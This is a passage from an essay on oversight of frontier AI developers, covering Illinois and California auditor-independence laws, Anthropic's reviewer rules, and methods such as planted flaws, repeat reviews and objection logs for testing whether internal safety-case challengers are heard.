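| California AB 1405 | Outside auditors who check an AI system's compliance with state law, from 2029 | No interest likely to impair independence, no auditing of one's own work, and no job talks with the company during the audit |
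| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state to designate them as verifiers | They must manage conflicts and stay free of the company's control, and pay may not depend on the result |

Illinois and California have passed binding laws, but the main duties have not started yet. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. California and New York do not require one, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

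The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including whether it has followed its own published safety framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit with a weak safety case. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. An auditor could use that assessment to report that an in-house challenger has no influence despite the title.

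The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and may hire the same one again. The ban on results-based pay stops a company from paying extra for a favorable report, but not from replacing the auditor the next year after an unfavorable one. The Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from the factories, but neither state has done this with AI developers.

Illinois also gives employees some help with reporting. The act defines "covered employees" as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include an in-house challenger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must run an anonymous reporting process, update the employee who made the report every month and send directors a summary every quarter. But anonymity may not protect a specialist if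 only three people in the company could have written the report.

California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules about jobs. An auditing firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. The final law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could apply the day after it ends. This leaves a gap, because an auditor who hopes for a job can soften a report as easily as one who has an offer. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", which appears to leave out employees reviewing their own employer's work.

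SB 813 has a similar ban on results-based pay, but no developer has to hire one of the organisations the state designates, according to the law's text as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Joining the EU code is also voluntary. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit team could do the assessment.

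#### Anthropic's rules for outsiders and employees

Anthropic's test for outside reviewers is in some ways stricter than the state laws. It covers the personal relationships of the reviewers and of everyone above them in their organisation. It also requires reviewers to have a reason to be candid. A team doesn't qualify if its income and standing depend "entirely" on further work with Anthropic and other AI developers, but a group that depends on AI developers for 90% of its work could still qualify.

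No employee could pass this test, because a salary is a financial interest. The policy sets no separate conditions for the staff who give internal feedback, so management decides their pay, promotion and shares in the ordinary way.

Full outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, list of changes). It doesn't need the executives to agree that a review is necessary. However, the company revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and the board can approve further changes after consulting the Trust. Another revision could remove the powers that the Trust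 gained through the April one, though the company has promised to publish any change.

Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose among recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A board member can receive reports about that officer. These protections are sensible, but they don't quite fit a challenger's work. She may think the company followed every rule and still reached the wrong conclusion, which isn't a breach. The yearly outside check of the policy has the same limit because it covers procedure, not substance.

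### Finding the weakest step

Which terms matter most depends on where a particular challenger tends to fail. The following invented figures show an inside and an outside reviewer's chances of succeeding at each step with a flaw that should change a decision, given that the previous step succeeded.

| Reviewer | Finds it | Reports it | Gets it acted on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
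| Outsider | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The insider is about twice as likely to get the flaw fixed, even though she keeps quiet about 30% of what she finds. The outsider becomes the more likely of the two only if the insider's chance of reporting falls below about 0.35, because 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.80 is roughly the outsider's 0.17.

If the two work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.34) × (1 − 0.17), or about 0.45. Raising the insider's chance of reporting from 0.70 to 0.90 would bring the insider's chance of success alone to 0.43. A company that can't afford a second reviewer could therefore get almost the same benefit by protecting the first one, if better terms raise reporting that far.

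The two reviewers may not find flaws independently. At worst, the outsider finds only flaws that the insider has also found, and the combined chance falls from 0.45 to 0.41. The drop is small because, in this example, the outsider helps mainly by reporting flaws that the insider would have kept to herself.

An average reporting rate can also hide a failure to report the most serious flaws. Suppose the insider reports 90% of minor flaws, which make up two-thirds of the total, but only 30% of the remaining third, which would delay a launch. Her average is still 70%. But her overall chance on the flaws that would delay a launch is 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.80, or about 0.14, which is lower than the outsider's 0.17 if his chances stay the same. Anyone measuring these numbers should therefore keep serious flaws separate from minor ones.

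### Planted flaws and repeat reviews

To estimate a challenger's chance of finding a flaw, a company can have somebody outside the review plant known errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a test result that doesn't support the claim above it, and count how many the challenger catches. If she catches 12 of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With the other two chances unchanged, the insider's overall figure would lie between 0.20 and 0.45. Even a rough test could therefore be useful, though the outsider's figures would need testing too.

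Planted flaws reveal less about whether a challenger will report a real flaw, because a challenger who suspects that an error was planted risks nothing by mentioning it and may even want the credit. The test is also better suited to errors that someone can insert into a document, but the worst flaw may be a hazard that nobody thought to include.

A manager who wants the challenger to score well can plant easy errors or hint at where they are. The challenger can also compare versions and look for suspicious edits instead of reading the argument. Outsiders should therefore write the errors, preferably based on real mistakes in older safety cases, and keep a sealed list of them. They must also make sure nobody bases a decision on the altered copy.

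Repeat reviews come closer to real conditions. An outside team reviews the case using the same evidence as the insider, without seeing her findings. If the team reports a flaw that she didn't, she either missed it or withheld it, and her dated private notes may show which. If the company repeats one in five reviews, chosen at random, a challenger who softens five reviews has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one of them repeated. That could deter her, and she can also cite the risk to managers who press her to tone down a finding.

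This test takes a lot of work. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. The company can also undermine the test by choosing which reviews to repeat, hiring friendly outsiders or giving them less evidence than the insider had. Having someone outside the company pick the reviews at random would prevent the first problem. To address the other two, the board committee could choose the outside team and ask it to list the evidence it couldn't see.

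### Logs and departures

A log of objections and replies is the easiest way to estimate how often people act on a challenge. Each entry needs a date, a severity rating that the challenger gives before the reply, the reply itself and any resulting change. The log leaves out concerns the challenger never wrote down, so it measures only how people respond to the objections she recorded.

The simplest way to game the log is with trivial objections. If managers accept 45 minor ones and reject the five that would have delayed the launch, the log shows that they acted on 90%. They can also settle awkward matters in conversation, so that nothing enters the log, or accept an objection and never make the change. An outsider should read all the serious entries, check some of the promised changes and ask the challenger whether anything is missing.

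Departures may reveal pressure on challengers that the log doesn't show. The board can record how long challengers stay, where they go next, and how their pay and promotion compare with colleagues' at the same level. It should interview anyone who leaves, without the managers whose work that person reviewed being present. Anthropic's policy helps because it forbids agreements that would stop former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company.

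Departures from a small team are hard to interpret. If 15% of a company's staff leave in an ordinary year, a team of five has about a 16% chance of losing two or more members even if nothing is wrong. A team that nobody leaves may be well protected, or its members may have learned not to object. A company can also keep a critic but give her nothing important to review, or promote her out of reviewing altogether. The board should therefore count moves out of the role as departures, and check what the people who stayed were allowed to examine.
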